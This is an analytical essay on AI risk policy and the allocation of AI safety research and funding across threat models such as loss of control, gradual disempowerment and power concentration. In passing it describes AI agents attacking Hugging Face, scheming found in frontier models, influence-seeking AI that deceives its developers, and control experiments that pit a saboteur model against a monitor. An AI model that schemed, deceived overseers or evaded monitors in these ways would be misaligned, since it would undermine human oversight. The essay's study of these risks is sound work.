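In 2023 Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The government planned to discuss risks "such as misuse, loss of control and societal harms", according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The United States, China, more than two dozen other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI, whether deliberate or unintentional. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test models.

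In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, but would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The United States removed "safety" from the name of its institute a few months later. A security agency normally protects people from an attacker, so the new name suits misuse better than accidents or slow social change. But the British institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. It continued to study loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

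The incidents of 2026 made loss of control a more prominent political issue, but the American government responded mainly with voluntary measures. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes it as a one-page document under which each company maintains internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. These measures could help with almost any threat, but they leave companies and their auditors to decide which threats to look for.

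President Trump called the accord morally binding, though nobody can enforce it in court. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. The president's AI task force later met the signatories and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor with real access could make the accord much more useful than its wording suggests.

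The American government has little capacity to check the companies' claims itself. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the federal testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared political interference with its findings, while others hoped it would gain influence and money.

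The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in May, their first since 2024. IANS reported in November that they had agreed to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI-related incidents. The channel would be most useful after an event that both governments recognise as an accident. A slow decline in citizens' influence gives them no incident to report, and both governments may be unwilling to discuss the subject.

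### Five explanations

The four legal texts all name loss of control, but none specifically requires companies to assess gradual disempowerment. A good explanation of what governments act on should account for this difference, since both threats were largely speculative when lawmakers and officials wrote the texts.

Earlier disasters might explain some of the threat models governments act on. People have used chemical weapons and nuclear bombs, and cyberattacks are common, so it isn't surprising that governments worry about AI making such attacks worse. But earlier disasters don't explain why California's SB 53 covers loss of control, because no AI had caused mass casualties by escaping its developer when the law passed.

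Legal precedent better explains how the definition spread. New York replaced much of its law with California's text, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes, and Illinois modelled its bill on both. The European drafters also took international approaches into account. The three state laws are therefore closer to one decision than to three independent ones. Precedent doesn't explain California's original choice. SB 53 cites an expert report on frontier AI that the governor commissioned, which suggests that expert opinion had some influence before there was a law to copy.

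Identifiable victims are a poor explanation for which threats governments act on. Someone who loses a job offer because of biased software is much easier to identify than a possible victim of a future AI-designed virus. Yet the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risk instead of more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. The sponsor of the Illinois bill wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats. Identifiable victims matter more for other laws, such as the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Congress had not passed a comparable law on catastrophic risk.

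Governments might prefer to act on threats they can measure. Testers can ask a model for help with a weapon and have specialists judge its answers, but loss of control is harder to test. Apollo Research argues that policymakers lack "an actionable, shared understanding" of loss of control, even though it appears in SB 53, the European code and a bill in the US Senate. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) covers everything from an AI rapidly copying itself out of a company to gradual disempowerment. Experts also disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that undermine human control will become a significant risk, according to the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British parliament.

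Lawmakers covered loss of control despite these difficulties. The American states avoided some of them by counting casualties and dollars instead of measuring control. Governments could also measure parts of gradual disempowerment, since statistical offices already publish the wage share of national income. It is much harder to establish how far a particular AI model lowered that share, and a law that places duties on individual developers needs some link of this kind.

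An existing agency can make a law easier to pass because lawmakers don't have to create a new one. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois to its emergency management and homeland security agency. Both agencies were built to respond to sudden disasters, which fits the laws' definition. But New York chose its Department of Financial Services (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)), which normally supervises banks and insurers. If a financial regulator can oversee AI that helps make biological weapons, a labour department could oversee AI that replaces workers, so the lack of an agency is a weak reason for ignoring gradual harms.

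Low cost to industry is more persuasive as an explanation of what governments ask companies to do. California's legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists in Illinois urged lawmakers to help create a "de facto" national standard. A company that already complies in California gains from a similar law elsewhere because it avoids conflicting rules. The federal government accommodated industry further. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, when the White House announced the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

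Cost also helps explain why governments haven't adopted the main proposals against gradual disempowerment. A tax high enough to keep human workers competitive would cost companies far more than publishing a safety framework. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because legislators accept some costs and some measures against gradual harm would be cheap. The Illinois Senate passed its bill, including the audits, by 52 votes to 5. A law could require large developers to publish how often customers let AI make decisions without human approval, but none of these texts requires even that.

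### Why gradual disempowerment doesn't fit

A more basic obstacle is that California's definition applies its damage threshold to each incident separately. An AI-run cyberattack that destroys $1.2 billion of property is clearly large enough to count. If AI agents commit 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each, the total is $2 billion, but no single theft comes close to the threshold. The thefts would not count as catastrophic under the law unless officials could treat them as one incident.

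Even without the words "single incident", the definition would not cover gradual disempowerment. Suppose a company replaces 100,000 workers with AI over ten years. Nobody is killed, and a job or a say in government doesn't normally count as property. The AI hasn't helped to make a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control, because it has done what the company wanted. Lawmakers would have to add a new kind of harm and a new kind of conduct to the definition.

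The European code allows for a wider range of threats. When companies look for further dangers, they must draw on examples such as risks to economic security and democratic processes, and must consider whether the harm would be irreversible. But they assess these dangers model by model. If 20 companies each supply 5% of the AI that replaces human work, each could reasonably conclude that its own model makes little difference, even if their combined effect is enormous. The code mentions collusion and conflict between AI systems only as possible sources of risk. Threats that depend on many companies or systems are therefore the hardest to address with rules for individual models.

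Governments can address parts of gradual disempowerment without using the term. Labour, competition and election laws already deal with harms that build up over years, and applying them doesn't require proof that an AI did something unusual. But each covers only one part of society, so an agency responsible for wages has little reason to study how falling wages affect elections.

The laws differ in how easily they could change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update who and what that state's law covers, but this review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new office can recommend any change to the state's law in the annual reports it must produce from 2028.

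### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think governments already pay too much attention to catastrophe. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a November 2025 preprint by El Louadi, argues that the idea of existential risk works mainly as an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and the concentration of computing power. El Louadi thinks it diverts money and attention to rules for machines that don't exist. He also thinks it lets dominant companies escape antitrust and privacy rules by presenting themselves as the only credible experts on safety, while the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

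El Louadi's factual case rests partly on the absence of self-improving or strategically aware AI. The events of 2026 weakened that case, though OpenAI's agents were far from the lethal superintelligence whose plausibility he was criticising. His argument about companies' influence has more support. The White House accord leaves much of the oversight to the companies, and lobbyists welcomed a uniform state standard. But the state laws place most of their duties on the largest developers and spare smaller competitors, while a dominant company using safety rules to keep others out would want the opposite.

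*Testimony* (2026), a written submission to a New York Senate hearing, makes a narrower objection. It agrees that governments must regulate catastrophic risks but says that New York's definition leaves out "real and current harms", and it calls for controls on AI systems of all sizes. The definition does leave out these harms, but to show that catastrophic risk has distracted lawmakers, critics also need evidence that lawmakers would otherwise have done more about current harms.

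In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, emphasised its immediate harms or described its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but not less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

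This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument, in which people have only a fixed amount of worry to divide. It is weaker evidence about governments, because reading a few headlines is different from hearing the same warning for years, and legislators have limited time even if their concern has no limit. Still, the Illinois bill on catastrophic risk was one of eight in a package, so legislators can deal with several problems at once. The drafting of the European code gives the critics some support. Early drafts included infringement of fundamental rights among the main risks, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, but the final list omits it and keeps loss of control. However, companies must still consider fundamental rights among the wider risks, and other parts of the AI Act protect those rights more directly.

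In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that treating AI's future as inevitable narrows political debate. They compared one text from each of three groups: MIRI's case for a halt, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on harm to marginalised communities. They conclude that all three kinds of story have this effect, because fear of extinction leads to centralised control, optimism leads to deregulation, and some accounts of present harm make reform seem futile.

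Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison shows how a description of the future can contain a policy. But three texts can't show how much any of these stories influenced a law, and the charge of treating the future as inevitable doesn't fit two of them well. MIRI's call for a halt makes sense only if people can choose not to build superintelligence. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves write that DAIR regards AI as something people can reshape or reject.

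Gradual disempowerment also doesn't fit the division between catastrophe and present harm. El Louadi lists job losses and the concentration of computing power among the observable harms that governments should address immediately. Kulveit and his colleagues worry about the same developments because of their long-term effects. Both sides want governments to measure how AI affects wages and corporate power, and a government can do that without first deciding whether those effects could become an existential catastrophe.

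## How has the field's effort shifted, and is it too concentrated?

AI safety began with philosophers and mathematicians reasoning about a future superintelligence, but most of its technical researchers now run experiments on existing models. New threat models have usually started as arguments, and few people worked on them until there were AI systems to study. In 2025 most technical work was on the misalignment of single systems, and much less was on competition among many systems, gradual disempowerment or power concentration. The field may well be too concentrated, but the available counts can't settle this because they measure how much work people do, not how useful additional work would be.

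### From one argument to several

A timeline compiled in 2026 lists 323 events in AI safety since the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, opened in 2005. Only nine happened before 2014, and about two-thirds of those (six events) concerned foundations and strategy, compared with 6% of events since 2024. The comparison is rough because the early sample is so small and the compiler recorded recent years in much more detail. But the timeline shows almost no grants before 2014, and no AI system of the time resembled the kind people feared, so the early focus on sudden takeover almost certainly came from theoretical argument.

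Funding for AI safety grew after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico the next January. The foundation Open Philanthropy soon became the field's first large donor, and its annual spending on technical safety rose from about $1.2 million in 2015 to $43 million in 2017. But $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI, so the increase is weak evidence of how much safety research people were doing.

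By 2019, people in the field no longer agreed on why their work mattered. Richard Ngo left a conference on beneficial AGI with at least six separate arguments, which he set out in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). A person could accept any one of them and reject the rest. Ngo had previously thought the differences he noticed were parts of a single idea.

Tom Adamczewski, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, analysed the change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). Bostrom had combined misalignment with a sudden jump in AI ability, which he needed to explain both the treacherous turn and the decisive strategic advantage. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the jump but kept misalignment. They focused on the gap between AI and humans, because human values could lose importance even if no single AI dominates the others. Others dropped misalignment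 instead and worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values.

Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's. A newsletter summary noted that one of them doesn't explain why, if progress is gradual, people wouldn't fix misalignment while AI systems are still weak. Its writer answered that the problem might be obvious but still hard to fix, and that a slightly misaligned system could be useful enough to keep. This answer fits what happened in 2026, when OpenAI kept building more capable models after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

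Readers disagreed about whether anyone had changed their mind. One pointed out that some people already feared misuse of AI in 2010, and that the field may simply have come to include them. In another discussion, a participant thought the shifts would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety if the people who first made the arguments had abandoned them, but not if they had only changed their emphasis.

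### Two futures in one essay

Christiano's *What failure looks like*, from March 2019, describes two ways in which misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden takeover.

In the first half, AI makes it much easier to achieve whatever people can measure. A police force can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. An AI that tries many strategies and keeps those that lower the number has no reason to prefer prevention. People can correct such measures for a while, but eventually they need AI to work out the corrections, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Investors still own companies on paper, but their advisers mislead them about what the companies achieve. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

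The second half concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that wants influence will score well because good scores get it deployed, so developers can't use scores alone to tell it apart from a system that wants what they want. Influence-seeking systems would stay useful until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack. Christiano also warned that if people fix every small failure promptly, they may never get a medium-sized failure that serves as a warning.

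Researchers have since done far more work on the second half than the first. One likely reason is that they can put a language model in a situation where deception would benefit it and see what it does, but they can't run an equivalent experiment on a country's police, investors and legislature.

### When researchers had models to study

Christiano argued for continuous progress in 2018, before large language models had become widely useful, and the research grew once the models were available. A keyword count gives about 34 papers on mechanistic interpretability (working out how a neural network computes its answers) in 2020, 69 in 2021 and 657 in 2025. The count for reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods rises from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, but most of the later papers are probably not about safety, because companies had adopted these methods as an ordinary part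 of building AI products. Agent foundations, which needed no models, attracted less attention, and MIRI itself moved to policy.

Funding sometimes came before the research. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021, the year Redwood was founded. Redwood did not have a formal agenda for AI control, the study of how to get useful work from an AI that may be trying to sabotage that work, until 2023. Funders had also begun to move into governance before ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. Grants that the timeline classifies as governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023, so ChatGPT can explain at most the last part of the increase.

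Dedicated funding for evaluations came after the work had begun. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, started in 2022, but the timeline has no grants specifically for evaluations before 2024. From 2024 on, it lists about $97 million, mostly from public bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union. By then, governments had seen evaluators test GPT-4 and Claude before release.

Capable models also revived interest in an old threat model. Bostrom described the treacherous turn in 2014, when nobody could observe anything like it. In December 2024, Apollo Research reported scheming in five of the six leading models it tested. Researchers could now study a threat that had started as a thought experiment, even if they no longer expected a sudden jump in capabilities. Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups became prominent topics in 2025, but researchers still have no experiment for either that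 dozens of teams can repeat and improve.

### How many people work on AI safety?

An estimate from September 2025 puts the field at about 1,100 full-time workers:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Governance, policy, advocacy and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 |
| Technical share of the total | 75% | 55% |

On these figures, non-technical work grew much faster, but some of that growth may come from better counting. About half of the non-technical workers in the 2025 list were at organisations founded before 2022. Unless those organisations grew very quickly, the earlier estimate of 100 was probably too low.

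The estimate covers organisations that work explicitly on AI safety, so it leaves out many academics and company engineers who do similar work under another name. A reader from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI thought the center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. The list also overcounts in places. One organisation appears twice, with 10 workers in one entry and 40 in the other. A Cambridge research centre is listed with 25 people, but a reader from the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

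Staffing at AI companies is the largest uncertainty in the count. The list includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Reviewers of the technical literature guessed that more than 500 people at AI companies work on adjusting models' behaviour after their initial training. Including all of them would nearly double the technical total and make the field look more concentrated on the everyday behaviour of single models.

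### What technical researchers work on

An annual review of technical safety research groups papers and blog posts with similar methods or aims into agendas. The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. According to its *Methodology* page, the reviewers also guessed how optimistic each agenda is about the difficulty of alignment. An average-case agenda might work if alignment is moderately hard, while a worst-case agenda is meant to work even if alignment is extremely hard.

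The counts below cover the review's 74 agendas but not its separate lists for individual companies. Each range in the staff column runs from the sum of the reviewers' low estimates to the sum of their high estimates, rounded.

| Case the agenda targets | Agendas | Papers and posts | Staff estimates added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0 | 0 | None |
| Average | 25 | 327 | At least 550, with no estimate for 8 agendas |
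| Pessimistic | 19 | 166 | 230 to 660 |
| Worst | 18 | 175 | 230 to 700, with no estimate for 2 agendas |
| Not classified | 12 | 104 | 130 to 340, with no estimate for 1 agenda |

The staff totals are too uncertain to use as headcounts. The estimate is 5 to 50 people for control and "100+" for three of the average-case agendas. Even the low ends add up to more than 1,100, almost twice the 600 technical workers in the other estimate. Some people must appear under several agendas, and the reviewers may have used a broader definition of safety work. Papers can also appear more than once.

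The paper counts are better for comparing agendas with each other. Just over half of the classified papers target the pessimistic or worst case, so technical researchers haven't bet everything on alignment being easy. By subject, the work is less evenly spread:

| Subject | Agendas | Papers and posts | Share | Staff estimates added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and monitoring a model's behaviour | 25 | 222 | 29% | At least 310 |
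| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% | 380 to 930 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% | At least 360 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% | 15 to 75 |
| Many AI systems, or AI within society | 6 | 62 | 8% | 40 to 65 |
| Using AI to align AI | 5 | 25 | 3% | 20 to 80 |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 3 | 13 | 2% | 10 to 115 |

Almost four-fifths of the papers are in the three largest subjects, which mostly concern one model at a time. Only two of the six agendas on many systems or society are directly about aligning several AI systems with each other. Together they have 24 papers and 20 to 25 staff. Another agenda, on AI-assisted institutions and whole economic or cultural systems, comes closest to gradual disempowerment, with 13 papers and 5 to 10 staff. Nine agendas on deception, hidden knowledge, monitoring and control have 104 papers. These nine roughly match the second half of Christiano's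 essay, and they have eight times as many papers as the agenda closest to the first half.

None of the 74 agendas is mainly about power concentration, partly because *Methodology* excludes policy, strategy and misuse, where much of that work belongs. The reviewers also say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems a researcher can already write a paper about, so early work on vague problems is likely to be missing.

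The headcount of organisations gives an even smaller share. Of about 620 technical workers, it lists 11 under multi-agent alignment and 2 under the risk that one set of values or rulers becomes permanently entrenched. But it puts the research group of Jan Kulveit, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, under "interdisciplinary", and counts Forethought, which has studied AI-enabled coups, as non-technical. Overall, somewhere between 2% and 8% of technical effort seems to go to these three threat models, along with a larger but unknown share of non-technical effort.

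### Where the money goes

Funding has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed about as much as in all of 2025.

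Other funders are growing too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview, which advises donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The bulletin doubles that increase to estimate about $354 million for all of 2026, assuming that the second half of the year resembles the first.

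Totals from different sources are hard to compare. The 2026 timeline puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding for technical safety at about $28 million, a sixth of the foundation's own figure for its broader portfolio. Comparing the timeline's 2024 figure with the foundation's 2025 figure would suggest more than twelvefold growth, but the foundation's own figures show that its commitments roughly doubled.

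The totals also reveal little about threat models. Of $764 million in individual grants, the timeline lists $326 million under field-building, which includes training programmes and much of the money for Britain's AI Security Institute. It lists only about $1 million under interpretability, though the 2025 headcount lists more than 100 people in that category. At $200,000 each per year, $1 million would pay five of them for one year, so AI companies, investors and general grants to organisations must pay for most of the rest. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes 2025 commitments to one research organisation for technical research, field-building and other work, and a list of such grants can't show how much went to any one threat model.

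The field depends heavily on one foundation, Coefficient Giving. In 2025 it committed more than three times as much as two other large donors, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave or directed combined. Dependence on one source has hurt the field before. The FTX Future Fund announced about $160 million at its launch, but the timeline records only $18.7 million in grants to AI safety before the company behind the fund collapsed in November 2022. If Coefficient Giving's staff overlook a threat model, researchers who study it may have few other places to apply for funding.

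### Is the field too concentrated?

The critics' simplest evidence is the difference between what researchers fear and what they study. In the 2021 survey, specialists assigned 18% of the probability of an AI catastrophe to Christiano's scenario about easily measured goals, but under 2% of technical papers in 2025 were on the closest research agenda. A tenfold difference needs an explanation, even though the two shares needn't match. Some problems are harder to make progress on, and a less likely scenario can still deserve the next grant if few people are working on it.

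Many leaders of the field want a different balance. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked participants whether various problems should get more or fewer resources. Of the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average answer was +0.78 for that problem and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

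The survey is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks. One critic said that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended essays that promoted work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that participants' votes soon determined which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The critic also noted that the question didn't make clear whether the budget was fixed, so people who imagined it growing could ask for more of everything without cutting anything.

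Defenders of the current balance can argue, as one researcher did when asked to compare takeover by a scheming AI with gradual disempowerment, that takeover is itself underfunded. That is a good reason not to cut work on takeover, but it doesn't show that other threat models have enough funding. If Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion in a year, 5% of the increase since 2025 would be about $32 million, which could pay 160 people $200,000 each. That would be several times the number the review found working on many AI systems and society, and funding for takeover research could still more than double.

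The field may be shorter of talented people than of funding, though, as participants broadly agreed in their essays for the summit. If so, moving an expert in neural networks from deception to disempowerment would take needed expertise away from research on deception. But the same researcher pointed out that the two problems may require different skills. Economists, political scientists and historians could study how institutions stay responsive to citizens, and few of them would otherwise have worked on interpretability, so hiring them would take little away from research on takeover.

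A more serious reply is that gradual disempowerment offers fewer well-defined projects. A control researcher can have one model attempt sabotage and another monitor it, then measure how much the monitor catches. A disempowerment researcher must first decide what counts as a loss of influence. A funder who quickly gave $100 million to the field might get many vague reports. But projects often become well defined because people work on them. Redwood had no formal agenda for control when it received its first large grant, and many projects on Raymond Douglas's 2025 list were small enough for an undergraduate to start. The shortage of projects is therefore a reason to begin with small grants and expand the work that succeeds.

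The result also depends heavily on how papers are classified, because many agendas, such as interpretability, serve more than one threat model. Counting all the interpretability papers as work on many systems and society would raise that category's share from 8% to 34%. But a method that could apply to another problem doesn't help with it until somebody adapts it. For example, a tool that finds deception in one model won't help a regulator determine whether a hundred honest models are fixing prices.

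Some researchers also see gradual disempowerment as an extension of alignment, because aligned AI systems would work to protect their owners' influence. Like Davidson's objections to the disempowerment argument, this reasoning applies much less to power concentration than to the disempowerment of everyone.

The evidence supports expanding the small topics more strongly than it supports shrinking the large ones. When only a few dozen people work on a problem, another ten can investigate questions that nobody has tried to answer. The case for a large shift is weaker because nobody knows how quickly the small topics would run out of good projects.

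Better data could reduce the disagreement. Funders could publish how many applications they receive for each threat model and why they reject the ones they don't fund. If they turn down good proposals on power concentration for lack of money, the field is too concentrated. If hardly anyone applies, funders should recruit people and define projects first. AI companies could report how much staff time they spend on each threat model, which would fill the largest gap in the headcounts. Reviewers could also check how often people outside the original research area have used a method, and credit an agenda with a second threat model only when its work has helped there.

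None of this would measure what additional work achieves. A funder could test that by giving $500,000 to each of 40 teams, ten in each of four areas, and asking independent judges to compare the results after two years. The test would cost $20 million, about 2% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. The judges' own threat models would probably lead them to disagree about which results mattered, so the funder should choose judges with different threat models and publish their scores separately. Readers could then see whether a project impressed even the judges who thought the danger it addressed was unlikely.

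## How can priorities be set without knowing which threat model is true?

People who don't know which threat model is true can still set priorities by weighing how likely each scenario is against how much extra work would help if it happened. If p is a scenario's probability and L is a project's leverage in it, the expected value of one more unit of work on the project is

value = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

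with one term for each scenario. A measure that helps in most scenarios, such as protecting model weights, gains something from almost every term. Leverage is negative where a project does harm. To take invented numbers, suppose that openly releasing a certain model removes 4 units of risk if the real danger is power concentration, and adds 2 units if it is a sudden takeover. Someone who gives these scenarios probabilities of 20% and 30% should favour the release, because 0.2 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.2. Someone who puts sudden takeover at 50% instead gets −0.2 and should oppose it.

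### Why an unlikely scenario may deserve more work

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, argued that early safety research should generally address fast takeoff. If takeoff lasts years or decades, they expect concern about AI to spread through society, perhaps until it matches concern about climate change. People might then do hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before, knowing what kind of AI they were dealing with. Work done today would be a tiny part of that total. In a fast takeoff, hardly anyone else would have time to contribute.

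Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fast takeoff has a probability of 0.1 and people do 100 units of safety work before it is over, while a slower takeoff has a probability of 0.9 and people do 10,000 units. If the value of an extra unit is proportional to probability divided by total work, that ratio is 0.1/100 = 0.001 in the fast case and 0.9/10,000 = 0.00009 in the slower one. The extra unit is worth about 11 times as much in the fast case, even though that case is one-ninth as likely.

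Dividing by total work makes sense because nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes that such a problem is solved once work reaches a fixed threshold, and that work short of the threshold achieves nothing. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000 units, and is equally likely to be in each of the four tenfold ranges between them. Going from 10 to 100 units then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000. The second step takes a thousand times as much work, so each unit in it adds a thousandth as much. Expected returns therefore grow with the logarithm of the work.

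Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied this reasoning to estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, who compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the five decades after that. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so direct work on the early scenario looked about three times as valuable. But individual answers varied so much that the result is about 0.12 using the lowest answer to each question and about 150 using the highest.

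His second model assumed that work on a problem attracts more people to it, so an early boost keeps growing until the solution is needed. Under this model, work on the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions, and concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude.

He also suspected that people avoid preparing for unlikely early scenarios because they fear embarrassment. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will, in 99 cases out of 100, look as if they wasted their time. That doesn't make the decision to prepare wrong, though he accepted that a field that seemed too confident about early AI could lose credibility.

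### When the unlikely scenario is nearly hopeless

One forum participant used the same rule to reach the opposite conclusion. He gave an 80% probability to a slow takeoff and 20% to a fast one, then compared two strategies. The first had a 50% chance of working in a slow takeoff and none in a fast one, while the second had a 5% chance in either. Overall, the first had a 40% chance of working and the second 5%. On these numbers, the first strategy is better as long as the probability of a fast takeoff is below 90%.

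This participant was answering someone who thought people were planning for a slow takeoff because they couldn't bear to think about a fast one. His example shows they may have a better reason, because a lack of other workers raises leverage only if extra work has some prospect of success. If success in a fast takeoff were 100 times harder to influence than the earlier example assumed, the 11 to 1 advantage would become a disadvantage of about 1 to 9.

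A reader raised a similar question with Cotton-Barratt and Ord, asking whether their argument depended on how optimistic someone was about alignment in each kind of takeoff. The reply was that it did, but only modestly, because no existing argument about the difficulty of alignment was robust enough to justify confidence. This is a good answer to someone who only suspects that a fast takeoff would be hopeless, but it won't persuade someone who thinks they know why it would be.

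Shlegeris advises optimists to work on worse scenarios and pessimists to work on better ones. The same advice applies to timing, since the danger may be greatest if AI arrives soon and a good outcome most likely if it arrives late.

### Why strategy must not assume a fast takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord limited their conclusion to direct technical research. They warned that people choosing an overall strategy should not assume a fast takeoff, because their choices may change how likely one is.

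Suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of 10%, and humanity has a 20% chance of surviving it and a 70% chance of surviving a slower one. The overall chance of survival is 65%. A research programme that raises survival in a fast takeoff to 25% would add half a percentage point. But if publicity about the programme encourages developers to build self-improving AI, and so raises the probability of a fast takeoff to 12%, the overall chance falls to 64.6%. Anyone who assumes a fast takeoff would still see the programme as a success, because it improves the odds of surviving one.

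Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Safety researchers opposed it because people would find it hard to understand and control, which would be especially bad in a fast takeoff. But an AI that is hard to understand might also find it harder to improve itself quickly, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this might be a reason to prefer it. The example is dated, but the same question arises about any proposal to slow AI research, such as Amodei's waiting periods, because much of the benefit comes from changing which scenario happens.

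*We need breadth first AI safety plans* recommends planning for several possible futures at once, and favours plans that depend on few conditions or have several ways to succeed. It considers Barnett and Scher's comparison of four government strategies the broadest published plan, and notes that the halt they prefer depends on the fewest conditions. But the likelihood of each condition also matters. A plan that needs four independent conditions, each 90% likely, has a 66% chance of meeting them all, which is better than a plan that needs a single condition that is 10% likely. A halt depends on political will, which is unlikely.

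### How to divide a budget

A funder can extend the rule from one unit of work to a whole budget. Suppose the returns in each scenario are logarithmic and the funder wants to maximise

w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + w₃ ln x₃

where x is the total spending on a scenario, including what others already spend, and w is a weight that reflects its probability and how far extra work could help. The next unit spent on a scenario is worth w/x, so the funder should always spend it wherever w/x is highest.

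The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Existing spending | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Value of the next unit | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Best use of 20 new units | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Value of the next unit afterwards | 0.006 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

The first 5 new units go to scenario C, which brings its spending to 10 and lowers the value of its next unit to 0.020, the same as B's. The funder then divides the other 15 units between B and C in proportion to their weights, so B gets 9 and C gets 6 more. Scenario A is the most important of the three but gets nothing, because it already has more than its share. If the funder controlled all 120 units, A would get 60.

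This split achieves about a third more than dividing the 20 units in proportion to the weights. But giving all 20 units to C would achieve about 86% as much as the best split. A funder therefore gains much more from noticing which scenario others neglect than from calculating the exact shares.

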